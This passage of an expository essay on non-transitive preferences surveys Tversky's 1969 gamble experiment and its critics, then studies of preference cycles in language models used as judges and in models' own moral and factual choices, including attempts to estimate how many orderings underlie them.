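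Errors weaken the inference further. An agent that chooses *a* over *b* 90 per cent of the time may have a second ranking that it uses for the other 10 per cent, or it may have one ranking and make mistakes.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on cycles in individual choice shows how much depends on the treatment of frequencies. Tversky designed it in 1969 to produce cycles through his threshold rule, under which people ignore small differences on the more important attribute. He used five gambles:

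| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| *b* | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| *c* | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| *d* | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| *e* | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Tversky showed the chances of winning as sectors of a disc, which made the chances of neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. He expected people to take the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal, so they would choose *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, *c* over *d* and *d* over *e*. When comparing *a* with *e*, they would notice the difference in chances and choose *e*.

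From 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of cyclic preferences in a preliminary session. Each chose between two gambles in ten different pairs, 20 times per pair. Tversky counted *x* as preferred to *y* if the person chose *x* over *y* at least half the time, and he concluded that some participants had systematically cyclic preferences.

Critics challenged both Tversky's statistics and this definition. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found a significant violation in only one of the eight participants. Regenwetter and colleagues replaced the definition, testing whether mixtures of rankings could explain Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Many of these studies had been designed to elicit cycles, but they found that much of the evidence was consistent with transitive preferences.

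Under Tversky's definition, a three-cycle needs only 11 of 20 choices at each step, or 33 of 60 in total. Rejecting every mixture of rankings at the usual 5 per cent level takes about 47 of 60. Someone with a stable cycle could still reach that number, and would exceed the limit of 2 on average if they made errors in fewer than a third of their choices.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but he objected to testing it with overall frequencies. Such a test assumes that every choice is an independent draw from the same mixture, although a person's preferences may change between sessions. Overall frequencies can also conceal cycles. Suppose a person prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* in 60 per cent of sessions, and has the reverse preferences in the other 40 per cent. Every session contains a cycle, yet the frequencies are the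 same as those in the table of mixtures above, so they would pass the test for transitivity.

Birnbaum therefore preferred to examine the whole pattern of answers in each session, and to repeat questions within the session to estimate how often people make errors. According to *Risky decision making*, attempts by Birnbaum and others to replicate Tversky's experiment did not reproduce the reported pattern. In two experiments that used the same gambles with hundreds of participants, very few people repeated a cyclic pattern.

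Unstable choices need not be cyclic, even in people with impaired decision-making. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the mixture test to people with damage to a brain area involved in valuing options. They chose 15 times between each pair from a set of five items. Their preferences varied more than usual, but the study describes them as transitive.

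For the inverse problem, the weakness of this evidence matters more than the dispute over methods. A stable cycle would show that an agent deciding by majority has at least three criteria, but experimenters have seldom established that a person's cycle is stable. If the cycle comes from changing rankings, the observer may learn how many rankings the person uses over time, which is different from the number of criteria.

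### Cycles in language models used as judges

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easy to collect many pairwise choices. Developers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, and several recent studies have counted the cycles in these judgements.

A judge can produce a cycle by favouring answers in a particular position. If it always chooses the answer shown first, and the pairs appear as *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *c* and *a*, its choices form a cycle even if it has no criterion for comparing the answers. Researchers therefore usually present each pair in both orders.

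Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction in a standard collection, the judge compared answers from three models. The researchers queried the judge twice for each order of the answers and averaged its preferences to reduce random variation and position effects.

GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive for 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models being compared were similarly capable. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements were non-transitive for 20.9 to 22.9 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce. For more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the answers. Its cycles are therefore poor evidence that it judges by several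 criteria.

GPT-4-Turbo gives a better case, because some of its cycles occurred on instructions where the order in which the answers were presented changed none of its three preferences. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to "latent comparison criteria", which could conflict as in rock-paper-scissors, but they do not estimate how many criteria there are. A single evaluator that compares options directly in pairs can also produce cycles, for instance by judging each pair on its most noticeable difference.

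When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, the cycles among the 20 models it judged disappeared. An observer with only these averages would have no evidence that the judge's choices on single instructions were ever cyclic.

In the same study, asking the judge to reason step by step before answering reduced its position bias but increased the number of non-transitive cases. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) similarly found that in pairwise ranking, reasoning made judgements more accurate but less transitive. It also found fewer violations of transitivity with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Cycles are impossible when a judge instead scores each answer separately and the researcher compares average scores.

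Rates from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers count different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of judgements about long answers, gives violation rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5. Its method treats a set of three answers as testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*. If the rates refer only to testable sets, choosing at random would produce a rate of 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent across all sets of three. Gemini-2.5's 15.3 per cent would then correspond to about 5.7 per cent of all sets, assuming the answers appear in random order.

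Most of this work treats cycles as a fault to correct. *ELSPR* (2025), for example, represents a judge's preferences as tournaments to remove non-transitive examples from its training data. For the inverse problem, the removed examples are the ones that might carry information about the judge's criteria.

### Cycles in language models' own preferences

In other studies, models give their own preferences instead of judging quality. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with choice experiments originally designed for people. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions trained to converse or follow instructions.

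Cycles were also rare in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which measures transitivity on a scale where 1 means no cycles. The lowest score was 0.957, for the small model Qwen 3 (8B). Llama 3.1 (70B) and OpenAI's frontier models scored 1.000. These scores set no upper limit on the number of criteria.

Moral choices were less orderly. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two acts was morally worse, such as setting traps to kill stray cats or spraying graffiti on a courthouse. The acts came in six sets of seven, and each act in a set violated a different moral principle. The researchers presented each set to every model in two orders, which gave 60 records of 21 choices each. They read the exact probability of each answer from the models, so random sampling did not affect the results.

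In 36 of the 60 records, the more probable choices formed a ranking, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24 per cent of tournaments on seven options are transitive. But only 8 records had a ranking that the model followed with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair. Thirteen fitted a mixture of rankings, so in the other 47 the model cannot have answered by drawing a ranking at random and following it.

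Swapping the order of the two acts in every pair changed the ranking or the violations for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst violation to the second least serious. An observer who tested only one order could mistake this sensitivity to order for moral criteria.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 records, which hid much of the disorder in them. After averaging, four of the five models had a clear ranking and fitted a mixture of rankings. One of the four was Gemini-2.5-Flash, although none of its 12 separate records had fitted a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the average ranking matched none of the separate records. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if every separate record fits one, the average must too, but the average can also fit when the separate records do not.

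Even the cyclic records cannot prove that a model had more than three equally weighted criteria, because three can produce every tournament on seven options. The experiment also required the models to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make their choices more transitive.

### An attempt to count the orderings inside a model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, estimate how many orderings underlie a language model's choices. They suggest that a model resembles a "parliament of thoughts", in which several internally consistent orderings together produce preference cycles. Seven openly available models compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks. In one task they chose the funnier joke, and in another they chose the person to sacrifice in a traffic dilemma from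 the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The other two tasks, which had correct answers, were to choose the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life.

Each question appeared in four wordings, with both orders of the items and random labels. The test was whether a single set of scores with random noise could explain the choices. Under such a model, if *x* usually beats *y* and *y* usually beats *z*, then *x* must beat *z* at least as often as *x* beats *y* and at least as often as *y* beats *z*. Nearly all the records violated this condition by more than chance would explain, and violations remained when the wording and order were fixed.

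Choices can violate this condition without forming a cycle. Frequencies of 90 per cent for *x* over *y*, 90 per cent for *y* over *z* and 70 per cent for *x* over *z* violate it, although the more frequent choices form the ranking *xyz*. Failing the test rules out one family of explanations with a single ordering, but an agent with one ordering could still fail if it made errors more often on some comparisons than on others.

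To estimate the number of orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that draws one of up to five orderings for each choice and follows it with some noise. They report an effective number, which gives less weight to orderings that the model seldom uses. The effective number is exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ), where πᵢ is the share of ordering i. It equals 3 for three orderings with equal shares and about 2.6 for shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent.

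| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The asterisks mark estimates from calculations that converged poorly. The highest values are also doubtful. The method cannot give a value above 5, even for a model with ten orderings, and in tests on artificial data it recovered up to four orderings well but was less reliable with five.

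Chawla and colleagues show that the extra orderings help to predict choices between pairs left out of the fitting, and they take this as evidence that the orderings are real. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

Orderings can improve prediction without each being a criterion. City populations have only one correct order, yet OLMo 3 7B has an effective number of 4.9 orderings on that task. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its most common one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items, and apply the idea of several value systems only to tasks such as the moral dilemmas. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from errors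 correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent evidence for the orderings.

The results for people illustrate that one can infer little about the number of evaluators from an effective number. The shares of 59, 26 and 15 per cent come from the answers of a large crowd of volunteers to the moral dilemmas. The effective number of 2.6 summarises their main patterns of opinion, but it would be far too low as an estimate of how many people answered.

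A mixture of orderings also cannot explain all choices by language models, because 47 of the 60 records of Wasson and colleagues fit no such mixture. Any frequencies that Chawla and colleagues' method can produce do fit one, because the method assumes a kind of noisy choice that is itself a mixture of orderings. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results may hold for their own data.

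In a mixture, a single ordering decides each choice, so the effective number is not a majority dimension either. To estimate a majority dimension, an observer would have to assume majority rule and look for the fewest rankings that reproduce the model's usual choices. With 50 items, those choices could in principle prove that there are more than five criteria, but only if the usual choice for each relevant pair stayed the same when the wording and order changed.
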